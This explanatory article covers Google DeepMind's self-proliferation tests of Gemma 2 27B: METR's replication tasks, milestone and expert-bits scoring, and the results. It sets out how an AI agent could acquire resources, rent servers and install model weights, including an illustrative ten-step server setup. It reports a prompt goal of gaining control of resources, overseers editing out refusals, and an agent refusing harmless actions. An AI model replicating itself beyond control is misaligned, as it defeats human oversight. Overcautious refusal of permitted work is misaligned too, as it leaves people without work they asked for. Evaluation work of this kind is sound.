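# Self-proliferation tests in Google DeepMind's Gemma reports

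## What is self-proliferation, and what was Gemma asked to do?

Self-proliferation is the ability of an AI agent to set up more agents on other machines and to obtain the computing power, or the money to buy it, that keeps them running. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its language model Gemma 2 27B for this ability on ten challenges. The model completed none of the challenges, but it completed 22 of their 45 intermediate steps. These results come from the model's technical report, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). DeepMind's reports on the later generations, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, contain no self-proliferation scores.

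### Gemma, open weights and agents

Gemma is a family of language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. Google's model card for Gemma 2, a public data sheet, says that the family is based on the same research as Gemini, the company's larger commercial models, and that Gemma models are small enough to run on a laptop, a desktop or a private cloud server (Google, 2024). Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Each size has a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned version, which is given extra training in following requests. DeepMind tested instruction-tuned models for dangerous capabilities but published self-proliferation figures only for the largest.

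Gemma's weights (another word for parameters) are open, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Gemini's users instead send text to Google's servers and get text back, so Google can log the requests, filter them, or switch the model off. Google can't do any of this with a downloaded copy of Gemma.

A language model alone only writes text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available commands. The model writes a command, often after some reasoning. The scaffold runs the command on a computer, then sends back the full record so far, including the new output, so the model can write the next one. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or someone stops it.

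The record has to fit into the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Gemma 2's window holds 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A failed software installation can easily print a few thousand tokens of error messages, so a Gemma agent would need a scaffold that shortens or discards old material. The Gemma Team does not describe its scaffold. For the method, it refers readers to the paper that introduced the tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2024.

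### The definition and its parts

The Gemma Team defines self-proliferation as an agent's ability to replicate autonomously. The agent must be able to "instantiate goal-directed agents on other machines" and acquire the resources, such as computing power, that those agents need to keep running. In practice, this involves four tasks.

- The agent has to come by money or computing power.
- It has to turn this into a working machine, with an account, suitable hardware and a way to log in.
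- It has to install a model and a scaffold on the machine and get both to run.
- It has to keep them running, which means paying the next bill, restarting after a crash and noticing when something has stopped.

An agent that manages the first three but fails at the last has set up a server that will shut down when the credit runs out.

The Gemma Team credits the idea to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The report's term is "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this capability to the extent that it can make money (by freelance work or cybercrime, for instance), spend it on more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy has failed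 and try another. The Gemma Team's wording doesn't include the last ability, though an agent would probably need it to do the rest.

The two definitions also differ on what the new agent has to be. METR's requires the system to install its own weights, while the Gemma Team's requires only goal-directed agents, which could run on another model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of hazards and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, agrees with METR on this point. It says a system self-proliferates if it can copy itself, including its weights and scaffold, outside its local environment. Under that definition, a copy elsewhere in the same data centre counts, and the system doesn't have to earn or steal any money.

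### Why test before releasing the weights

The Gemma Team describes publishing its weights as irreversible and acknowledges that this carries an inherent risk. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability after launch, its developer can restrict or withdraw access. Withdrawing the download of an open model doesn't disable the copies people already have, so test results can affect the decision to release it only if they are available beforehand.

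Kinniment and colleagues argue that once a system can spread copies of itself outside human control, it becomes much harder to estimate the limits of what else it can do. An evaluator would have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could spend what they earn on more copies, better scaffolds or further training. Even unsophisticated crimes such as ransomware could do serious damage at that scale.

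They also decided that a system could count as capable of autonomous replication even if it couldn't break out of its developer's servers. They wanted the threshold to be useful even if someone leaked or stole the weights, and if malicious users retrained the model to make it more capable. Gemma's weights are published deliberately, but anyone who downloads them has the same access as someone who stole them, so the reasoning applies equally to Gemma.

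DeepMind's case for releasing Gemma 2 rested partly on the tests and partly on a comparison with other models. The Gemma Team argued that larger and more powerful open models were already available, so Gemma 2 would have a negligible effect on the overall level of risk. This argument would have held just as well for a much more dangerous Gemma, provided that the competing models were more dangerous still. DeepMind could find out how much dangerous capability it was releasing only by testing the model directly.

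### METR's twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was a phishing attack on a real student who had agreed to take part. The experimenters intercepted the emails and acted as the student. A human graded each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.

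The researchers deliberately chose tasks easier than replicating and adapting in the real world. They were fairly confident that any system able to do that would solve most or all of the twelve tasks, so widespread failure would be evidence that a system lacked the capability. Of the 48 attempts, only 9 were completed and 3 partially completed. The completions were limited to four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles, and looking up an election result on Wikipedia.

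Four of the other tasks correspond closely to the parts of self-proliferation. No agent completed any of them.

| Task | What it bears on | Where the agents went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Create Bitcoin wallet | Holding and receiving money | One created a wallet, then got stuck in a loop looking for its credentials; the others never got past technical errors |
| Set up GPT-J, an open model | Getting a machine and running a model on it | One started a large server and copied relevant code onto it; another did not save the key needed to log in |
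| Create language model agent | Building a scaffold | One gave advice on how to do the task instead of doing it |
| Automatically restart agent | Keeping the agent running | Two never started the scheduling service that their plan relied on |

The Claude agent's attempt at the restart task illustrates these failures. It guessed the location of its own scaffold without checking, then tested its work by killing any process with "scaffolding" in the name. If the real scaffold had been on that machine, the command would have stopped the agent.

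Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their four agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. They added that this finding put no upper limit on the underlying models, since better scaffolds or further training might produce stronger agents from them. Their own data offered weak evidence of this. The release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version did, but each agent attempted each task only once, and the scaffold for the pre-release model had to work with a shorter context.

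A three-way grade also measures progress poorly on a hard task, a weakness that mattered for what DeepMind did next. An agent that gets stuck at the first command and one that gets stuck at the second-to-last may both be graded "not complete", and a developer hoping for early warning would want to know which it has.

### From Gemini to Gemma

DeepMind first published its findings on self-proliferation in a single sentence of *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. The team tested whether agents built on two of the models, Pro and Ultra, could do difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and self-improving. It cited Kinniment and colleagues and "did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most such tasks", so the agents may have come close on a few. The team gave no scores and did not name the tasks. It described such evaluations as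 an early warning system that shows where safety work will soon need investment, and it promised more detail in an upcoming paper, presumably the one by Phuong and colleagues.

DeepMind tested Gemma 2 27B on the suite from that paper, which has ten challenges divided into 45 intermediate steps, called milestones. DeepMind scored complete challenges and individual milestones separately, and also measured how much help the model would need from a human expert.

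The two documents that DeepMind and Google published about Gemma 2 do not list all ten challenges. In the model card, Google describes them as tasks that involve acquiring resources, executing code and interacting with remote systems. The Gemma Team names two, one of which is to install a Bitcoin wallet, which it calls the easiest of the ten. A wallet is a program that holds the keys to an amount of digital currency and can send and receive payments. It would be useful to an agent because creating one requires no bank, identity document or human signature. Installing a wallet does not give the agent any money, so the challenge covers only a precondition for earning and spending.

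The other is to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server, a computer rented over the internet. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) compare their own tests with DeepMind's in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. By their account, the DeepMind tasks had the agent authenticate itself to Google's cloud service, start a server there, and install and run Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They also list installing natbot, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, as a service that answers outside requests. They do not say which challenge each item belonged to, so natbot may have been part of a different one.

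*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a statistical paper that reanalyses some of the original data, identifies a third challenge, "Implement paper". It has four milestones, close to the suite's average of 4.5. The name suggests that the agent had to turn a research paper into working code, which would fit the Gemini Team's remark about self-improvement, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not describe the content. They report that Phuong and colleagues let agents built on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra start from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, ten times each, and that without guidance both models failed every time at all four.

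Pan and colleagues object to the design of these tests. In the DeepMind suite an agent installs somebody else's model, whereas in theirs a system has to produce a running copy of itself. They consider self-copying the more severe risk, because the copy could replicate again and an off-the-shelf model could not. They are probably right about Mistral 7B, which was small even by the standards of 2024. The objection is weaker for Gemma than for Gemini. To copy itself, a Gemini agent would first have to get its weights out of Google's servers, and installing Mistral does not show that it could. Gemma's weights are a public download, so an agent that can install one open model on a rented server could install Gemma there with much the same commands. It would need a bigger machine, because at two bytes per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, against about 14 for a model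 of seven billion.

### The cloud-server challenge, step by step

The sequence below is an illustration, not the suite's own list of milestones. It is based on ordinary practice and the similar METR task, in which the agent had to install GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on a rented Amazon server and confirm that the model could generate text. METR had already put working account credentials on the agent's machine.

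1. Find the credentials and check that the cloud provider accepts them.
2. Look at what is already running on the account. In one METR run a GPT-4 agent found no active servers and decided to create one.
3. Choose a type of server. If it is too small, the model will not fit into memory; if it is too large, the provider may refuse the request. One of METR's agents failed at this point because it never considered a smaller machine.
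4. Create a digital key for logging in, and save it to a file.
5. Allow remote log-ins through the provider's firewall, start the server and note its address.
6. Log in. The GPT-4 agent's first attempt failed because the permissions on its key file were too loose. It read the error message, tightened them and tried again.
7. Install the programming language, the libraries and the graphics drivers, in versions that work together.
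8. Download the weights to a disk with enough free space.
9. Write a short program that loads the model, send it a prompt and check that sensible text comes back.
10. Leave the model running as a service that survives a log-out or a restart. METR's GPT-J task did not require this, but self-proliferation does.

These steps are routine for an engineer who works with cloud servers. They are difficult for an agent because there are many of them and each depends on the ones before it. An agent that gets each step right nine times in ten, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish all ten steps in only about 35 percent of its attempts. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, as the GPT-4 agent did with its key file, and strong agents differ from weak ones largely in how often they recover. Kinniment and colleagues repeatedly saw agents fail to recover. The agents blamed the credentials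 when the fault was in their own code, or repeated the same failing command until somebody ended the run.

METR deliberately supplied the account credentials, which removed the first part of self-proliferation, acquiring resources, from the server task. Its agents often failed to open accounts with online services, and if every task had begun with a sign-up form, the results would have measured little else. As a result, an agent could pass the server task without being able to obtain a server on its own. Neither the Gemma Team nor Pan and colleagues make clear how much DeepMind's testers supplied at the start of the corresponding challenge.

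### Ability and inclination

All of these tests measure whether an agent can do something when a person asks for it, not whether it would do so unasked. Kinniment and colleagues made this distinction explicit. They supplied the motive themselves, writing in the standard prompt for the GPT-4 agents that the ultimate goal was to gain and keep control of as many resources as possible. When a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. One phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6 percent of the agent's actions.

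The Gemini Team ran a separate test that comes a little closer to spontaneous behaviour. It examined whether Gemini models could reason about the infrastructure around them and modify it. Without hints, the models were generally incapable of noticing the opportunity. But here too, the testers had given the models an incentive.

The Gemma Team does not report whether Gemma 2 27B refused any part of the ten challenges, or what the testers did if it refused. This makes failures harder to interpret, because a task could be left undone through either refusal or inability. Installing a Bitcoin wallet is a fairly harmless request, but METR's Claude agent sometimes refused quite harmless actions and insisted that it couldn't run commands on a server when it could. An instruction-tuned chat model of that period could plausibly have done the same.

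*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* says that either a malicious person or the model itself may start self-proliferation. With an open model, a person can start it even if the model has no inclination to proliferate, because anyone who downloads the weights can write the prompt and retrain the model if it refuses.

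## How are partial success and expert help scored?

For each model that DeepMind ran on the ten challenges, its results table gives four numbers.

| Measure | What it counts | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges passed end to end | Challenges that the agent finishes from the very start, without help | 10 |
| Challenges with success on all milestones | Challenges in which the agent succeeds at every intermediate step, though not necessarily in a single run | 10 |
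| Total successful milestones | Intermediate steps at which the agent succeeds, added up over all the challenges | 45 |
| Expert bits required to solve all tasks | Information that a human expert would have to supply for the agent to finish all the challenges | As low as possible |

Phuong and colleagues designed the measures as a series of fallbacks. Testers first let the agent attempt the whole challenge. If it never succeeds, they test it on the milestones one at a time. If it also fails a milestone, an expert helps it and the testers measure how much help it needs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) set out the mathematics of this procedure in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and tried it on ten tasks of their own.

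### Why complete runs are not enough

If an agent completes a challenge once in a thousand runs, testers would need a thousand runs, on average, to see one success, and a run can take hours. If they stop after ten, they will almost certainly record a zero, the same score an agent with no chance of success would get. This matters for dangerous tasks because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, even a low probability of success may be unacceptable.

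Developers who count only complete runs also find out late that models are improving. If a challenge has ten steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right half the time finishes about one run in a thousand. At 80 percent per step it finishes about 11 percent, and at 95 percent about 60 percent. A developer who gave three successive models ten runs each might see zero successes, then one, then six, even though the underlying skill had improved fairly steadily. Højmark and colleagues note that such jumps can make an ability seem to emerge from nowhere, which makes it hard to predict what the next model will do.

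*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, recommends evaluations that capture gradual improvement over pass-or-fail ones, and gives the suite's milestones as an example. It also points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they need a warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare safeguards. If scores stay at zero until a model is nearly dangerous, developers can't set such a threshold.

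Milestones also make the results easier to report. *Gemini* gave its verdict only in words, so readers had to guess how close the agents had come to succeeding. A count of completed steps gives readers a number, though they may still disagree about what it means.

### Prepared starting states

In the milestone method that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe, testers divide a challenge into ordered steps and run the agent several times on each step from a prepared starting state (ten times in the Gemini tests). The Bitcoin wallet challenge has three milestones: download the software, create a wallet, and generate an address. To test the last one, testers give the agent a machine that already has the software and a wallet, and ask it to generate an address.

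According to Højmark and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues took these states from a solution written by a person, and started the agent as if it had done the earlier steps itself. In their own experiments, Højmark and colleagues mostly let the agent produce the states. They ran it 100 times on the first milestone, kept the successful runs, and began each try at the second milestone from one of these, picked at random. This lets the agent continue from its own work, but the method fails when the agent never gets past a milestone, because there is no successful run to continue from. That would happen often on challenges as hard as those in DeepMind's suite. A human-written state lets the testers examine the later steps even then.

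An agent can pass later milestones even if it fails earlier ones. For example, an agent that can't download the wallet software, but can create a wallet and generate an address once it has the software, scores two out of three. Without help, it would not have reached either of those steps. So Gemma 2 27B, which passed 22 of 45 milestones, did not necessarily get about halfway through any task. The total also gives every milestone the same weight, whether it takes one command or hours of debugging.

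A prepared state can make a step easier than it would be in a real run. The person who prepared it saved the login key in a sensible place and installed the right version of every library, whereas an agent that reached the same point on its own may have left an installation half-finished. That agent also has a long record of its own errors, which takes up space in Gemma 2's small context window. But a prepared state can also make a step harder, if the person chose tools or a file layout that the agent would not have chosen. The "transport assumption", as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it, is that an agent's success rates in deployment are no higher than those measured from prepared states. They stress that the tests do not check this assumption.

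The reward for all this preparation is more information from the same number of tries. If an agent passes the first milestone one time in ten, then about 90 of 100 complete runs end there and reveal nothing about the rest of the challenge. Starting it separately at each milestone gives 100 observations of every step. The testers can then estimate the chance of completing the whole challenge by multiplying the success rates:

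P(challenge) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Højmark and colleagues prove that this estimate varies no more from one round of testing to the next than an estimate from the same number of complete runs, and it usually varies much less. For example, if an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each of four milestones, its true success rate is 6.25 percent. An estimate from 100 complete runs has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, while one from 100 tries at each milestone has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The formula holds only if every successful run goes through the same milestones in the same order, so the method tends to underestimate agents that could succeed another way.

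### Passing every milestone and failing the challenge

A model can succeed at all the milestones of a challenge without ever completing the challenge. The agent may need only one success in several tries to pass a milestone, but it has to succeed at every milestone in the same run to complete the challenge.

Take four milestones, and an agent that succeeds at each of them half the time. The chance that it fails one milestone ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that it succeeds at least once at all four is therefore (1 − 1/1,024)⁴, about 99.6 percent. A single complete run, however, succeeds with probability (1/2)⁴, which is 6.25 percent. Even if the testers allow ten complete runs, they will see no success at all slightly more than half the time. For weaker agents the gap is wider:

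| Success rate at each of four milestones | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at all four | Chance that one complete run succeeds | Chance of at least one success in ten complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 63% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 6.25% | 48% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 41% | 99.5% |

An agent with a 20 percent success rate at each step would more often than not get full marks on the milestones, but would complete the whole challenge only once in 625 runs on average. These figures hold if the tries are independent and one success is enough for a pass. The Gemma Team does not say how many tries Gemma had at each milestone or how many successes it needed.

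Researchers who study agent reliability call the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. A milestone that requires one success in ten tries is scored by pass@10. If four milestones are equally hard, the chance of a complete run is the same as pass^4 for any one of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the sampling error in estimates of both measures.

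Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues build their analysis around how much progress an agent loses when it fails. In some settings, the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed and repeats only the failed step. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing each of four steps then needs eight attempts on average, two for each step. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs an average of 30. Success on all milestones is therefore a better guide to what an agent could do with somebody saving its progress than to what it could do alone.

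### What a bit measures

Counting completed milestones gives an agent no credit for almost completing one. To measure how close the agent came, Phuong and colleagues asked how many bits of information an expert would have to give it.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the agent proposes eight equally plausible commands and an expert knows which is right. She could identify it by answering three such questions: is it in the first half of the list, is it in the first half of the remaining four, and is it the first of the last two? Picking one of eight therefore conveys log2(8) = 3 bits. Picking one of two conveys 1 bit, and picking one of a thousand conveys about 10.

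When the options are not equally likely, the expert's pick provides −log2(p) bits of information, where p is the probability that the agent would have chosen that option itself. An option with a probability of one in eight still provides 3 bits, one with a probability of one half provides 1 bit, and one that the agent was certain to choose provides none. This is general information theory, which Claude Shannon worked out in 1948. DeepMind's rule for counting an expert's picks differs from it slightly.

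The same formula covers text that the expert writes herself, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If she were sending a command to someone who runs the same model, she would need to transmit only the information that the model could not predict. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this connection to compress files with language models. Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, reduced Wikipedia text to 8.9 percent of its original size, not counting the size of the model, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip, a standard compression program.

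The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their bits add up. If a command has five tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, almost 1 and 1/16, it takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 8 bits. Half of those bits come from the least likely token. If a model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token takes about 17 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as an upper estimate, but a token to which the model gives a probability below 1 in 100,000 takes more.

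### How the suite counts an expert's help

Højmark and colleagues give the rule for scoring help in expert best-of-N, a procedure in which an expert chooses among the agent's own proposals. Before each action, the agent writes N proposals. The testers sort them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one she expects to make progress. If she picks the i-th proposal, her help counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits.

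| Place of the expert's pick | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 8.1 |

The rule assumes that the right proposal is in place i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2 for the top place, then 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. Agreeing with the model adds fewer bits than overruling it, which is sensible if the bits are meant to show how far the model was from acting correctly on its own. The probabilities also fall slowly. If they halved with each place, a pick from place 16 would add 16 bits instead of 8.1.

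Suppose an agent takes five steps to rent and log in to a server, and the expert picks the proposals it ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd, 1st and 2nd. The steps are scored at 1, 1, 3.6, 1 and 2.6 bits, about 9.2 in all. Three of those bits come from steps where the expert accepted the agent's top proposal, because even a first-place pick counts as log2(2) = 1 bit, the minimum for any step.

Højmark and colleagues illustrate a problem with this minimum by imagining a debugging task in which the model, after finding the bug, also has to print "hello world". Almost any model that found the bug can do this, so the task is hardly any harder, yet the count goes up by one bit. With enough such trivial steps, an easy task reaches the same count as a hard one, so a long challenge can have a high count partly because it is long. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can reliably turn the bits into a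 chance of success.

Sometimes none of the proposals is good, so the expert has nothing to pick and the formula would give infinitely many bits of help. Højmark and colleagues left such runs out of their averages. As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues take a solution written by a person and add up −log2(p) over its text, including the reasoning that leads to each command. Most of the bits in the published totals probably come from these written solutions. Gemma's total is over 12,000 bits, while picking even the 16th proposal adds only about eight.

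### What the bits add and what they depend on

The bit count can distinguish between failures that get the same milestone score. One agent fails to log in to its server because it usually sets the wrong permissions on its key file, though the right command is its second choice. Another doesn't know that it needs a key. Both score zero for the milestone, but the first needs only 2.6 bits of help, while the second may need the whole procedure explained. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a more worrying case, in which a system barely fails every component of a dangerous task. The system would seem safe, but it might reach the required level by learning from what it sees while it works. On this suite, such a system could score zero on all 45 milestones, and only a low bit count would show how close it was to passing them.

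The count is much less precise than a total like 12,462 suggests, because it depends on which solution the expert chose. There are usually several ways to install a program. If the model gives a probability of one half to the command for one installer and one in 64 to the command for another, the same progress takes 1 bit of help or 6, depending on which installer the expert uses. A solution with more steps adds more bits. Ideally the testers would count the least help that is enough across all possible solutions, but one written solution can show only that a certain amount is enough.

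Wording affects the number of bits even when the route is the same. A comment in a script does nothing for the task, but 20 tokens of comment at 4 bits each add 80 bits, more than nine times as many as the pick from place 16. The formula measures how surprising a text is to the model, regardless of whether the surprising part was useful.

Help can take thousands of times more bits in one form than in another. Rinberg and colleagues let Claude Haiku, a small model, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempted solution and then revise it. One of their tests was GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Naming the right option takes 2 bits, and ten yes-or-no answers take 10. Opus's full written answers averaged 606 tokens, or about 10,000 bits at the upper estimate. An expert who writes out a solution is therefore using many more bits, even where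 a hint would have been enough.

The amount of help also doesn't show how much it improved the result. On school mathematics problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, Haiku corrected 23 percent of its mistakes after Opus answered ten questions from it. Haiku still corrected 19 percent when it answered its own questions with no outside information, so most of the benefit came from taking a second look. An agent in the DeepMind suite might likewise have recovered from some of its failures with another try and zero bits of help.

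Adding up the bits over ten challenges is also a problem because the hardest challenges dominate the sum. If one challenge needs 5,000 bits and another needs 20, a new model that completes the easier one without help lowers the total by less than half a percent. The total would hardly change even if this were the first complete success, which would be the most important result in the table for anyone worried about self-proliferation.

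The total also depends on the expert's judgement. She has to predict whether a proposal will make progress, and if she is cautious she may pass over one that would have worked and choose a later one, which raises the total. She also has to read many proposals at every step, which is why Højmark and colleagues consider the method far harder to scale up than milestones. The totals are more useful for comparing models than on their own, provided that the testers use the same written solutions for all of them, because odd wording in a solution then raises every model's total. Even so, a model that happens to phrase its commands the way the expert does will get a lower total without being more capable.

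## What did Gemma 2 27B score?

Gemma 2 27B completed none of the ten challenges from start to finish. It succeeded at every milestone of one challenge and at 22 of the 45 milestones overall, and it would have needed 12,462 bits of expert help to solve everything. The *Gemma 2* report lists these scores alongside those of two closed Google models: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the next generation.

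| Measure | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete challenges passed | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Challenges with every milestone passed | 1/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 |
| Milestones passed | 16/45 (36%) | 22/45 (49%) | 25/45 (56%) |
| Bits of expert help needed for all ten challenges | 13,026 | 12,462 | 11,046 |

The 0/10 counts challenges, so it means that Gemma failed ten different tasks, not that it failed one task ten times.

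### The Gemma Team's reading

The Gemma Team notes that Gemma completed more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and likens this to the results of its hacking tests. It adds that Gemma still had low capabilities on complete tasks, because the model could not pass even the easiest challenge, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The team does not comment on the bits, or on Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over Gemma in milestones.

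Gemma 2 27B passed six more milestones than Gemini Ultra, though neither model could finish a challenge. Google announced Ultra in December 2023 and offered it only through its own servers, where it could monitor the model's use and switch it off. About six months later, Google published Gemma 2 27B's weights, which anyone could download and run on their own hardware without that oversight.

The scores give little support to DeepMind's argument that Gemma 2 would hardly change the overall risk because more powerful open models already existed. Both models that Gemma 2 was compared with on these tests are closed. The Gemma Team compared Gemma 2 with Llama 3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, on ordinary benchmarks, but published no self-proliferation score for Llama. There is also no score for any earlier Gemma model, so the results don't show how quickly the family was improving.

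The wallet challenge, which Gemma failed, is the only one for which the Gemma Team reports Gemma's individual result. Gemma also passed all the milestones of one challenge. If that challenge was the wallet, Gemma passed its three milestones separately but never all in one run, which would be normal for an unreliable agent. An agent with a 30 percent success rate at each step and ten tries per step has a 92 percent chance of passing all three milestones. It would complete a full run only 2.7 percent of the time, so there is about a 75 percent chance that ten full runs would all fail.

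The Gemma Team doesn't identify which challenge Gemma completed. The wallet challenge seems more likely than the others, since it has only three milestones. If it was another challenge, Gemma could do every part of a harder task but failed at least one part of the easiest.

### Milestones and bits disagree

Gemma falls between the two Gemini models on both milestones and bits, but not at the same point.

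| Comparison | Additional milestones | Reduction in bits | Reduction per additional milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ultra to Gemma | 6 | 564 (4.3%) | 94 |
| From Gemma to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 1,416 (11.4%) | 472 |
| From Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 1,980 (15.2%) | 220 |

By milestones, Gemma is two-thirds of the way from Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro. By bits, it is only 28 percent of the way.

Llama 2 used about 0.7 bits per character when it compressed Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size. At that rate, Gemma's total is equivalent to about 3,000 words of instructions. Gemma differs from Ultra by about 130 words, or one paragraph, and from Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 330 words. Commands are probably harder to predict than encyclopedia articles, so the equivalent instructions would be shorter, but the proportions would be the same.

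The bit totals do not convert into meaningful probabilities. If each bit halved the chance of success, Gemma would have a one in 10^3,751 chance of solving all ten challenges unaided, which is 10^170 times better than Ultra's. On the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used to check the expert-help method, the method's estimates correlated little with agents' actual success rates. A mismatch between bits and milestones is therefore unsurprising, but its size still needs an explanation.

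### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that Ultra had nearly passed the extra milestones that Gemma passed, so passing them raised the count by six but barely reduced the bits.

Ultra failed 29 milestones, Gemma 23 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 20. If nearly all the bits come from failed milestones, each failure needed an average of about 449 bits for Ultra, 542 for Gemma and 552 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average would rise like this if better models cleared the easy steps first. The gap between Ultra and Gemma is oddly small, though. Gemma failed six fewer milestones, which at Ultra's average would have lowered the total by about 2,700 bits, nearly five times the actual difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed three fewer than Gemma, which at Gemma's average would have lowered the total by about 1,600 bits, not far from the actual difference of 1,416.

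Gemma may also have needed more help than Ultra on the milestones that both failed. Suppose Gemma passed every milestone Ultra did plus six more, and that Ultra had needed a total of 1,200 bits of help on those six. If Gemma then needed about 28 bits more than Ultra on each of the 23 milestones both failed, its total would be 564 bits lower than Ultra's, which matches the observed difference.

One reason to expect this is that larger models usually predict a written solution better, and Gemma is probably much smaller than Ultra, whose size Google has not published. The Gemma Team also fine-tuned Gemma mostly on answers written by a larger model, which may have lowered the probability it assigns to human phrasing. Gemma's short context window may also have forced the scaffold to drop earlier output that would have made the next command easier to predict, whereas Gemini 1.5 can take in more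 than a million tokens. Differences in tokenization can't be the cause, because Gemma 2 and Gemini use the same tokenizer.

A single milestone could also account for the whole gap if the testers scored it differently for the two models. For example, a milestone might take ten actions. If the expert always finds a good proposal in third place for one model, the help comes to about 36 bits. If no proposal is good enough for the other model, the testers have to use a written solution, and 200 tokens at 3 bits each come to 600 bits. The difference is 564 bits. These numbers were chosen to match the gap, but they are not extreme, so the total can depend heavily on when an expert gives up on a model's proposals.

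Luck may also have played a part. An agent that succeeds at a milestone 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries. If Gemma had six such milestones, repeating the whole test could easily change its count by one or two. A change that size would matter for Gemini 1.5 Pro's three-milestone lead over Gemma. Gemma's six-milestone lead over Ultra is harder to attribute to chance, although Ultra's count would vary too.

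The first two explanations are probably both partly right. Separating them would require the bits for each milestone and each model, which the Gemma Team did not publish.

### What the totals hide

Gemma's lead of six milestones over Ultra is a net figure. Gemma might have passed ten milestones that Ultra failed and failed four that Ultra passed. The totals don't even show that the two models passed any of the same milestones, because their scores add up to 38 and 45 milestones were available. Gemma's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores add up to 47, so those two must have passed at least two of the same milestones. The real overlap is surely much larger, because most models can pass the easy ones.

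The published total doesn't show how Gemma's 23 failed milestones were spread over the nine challenges in which it failed at least one. If they were spread evenly, Gemma was two or three milestones short on each. But it could also have been one milestone short on several challenges and failed the others almost completely. A slightly better model might then complete several more challenges at once, which makes this possibility more worrying for anyone using the test as a warning.

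The kind of milestone matters too. If most of Gemma's 22 successes were software installations, Gemma may have been almost unable to acquire resources. If they included opening accounts or making payments, a person who did the remaining technical steps could get much more use from the model.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe Ultra's results on the "Implement paper" challenge. If the Gemma Team reused those results, that challenge accounts for four of Ultra's 29 failures. Whether Gemma did any better on it is unknown.

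### The model card's one out of ten

Google's model card for Gemma 2 gives the 27B model a different-looking score, "1/10 challenges", on a line labelled "Self-proliferation early warning". The card describes the tests as assessing whether the model can "independently replicate and spread". From the card alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that Gemma completed one of the ten challenges on its own, but that conclusion contradicts the technical report.

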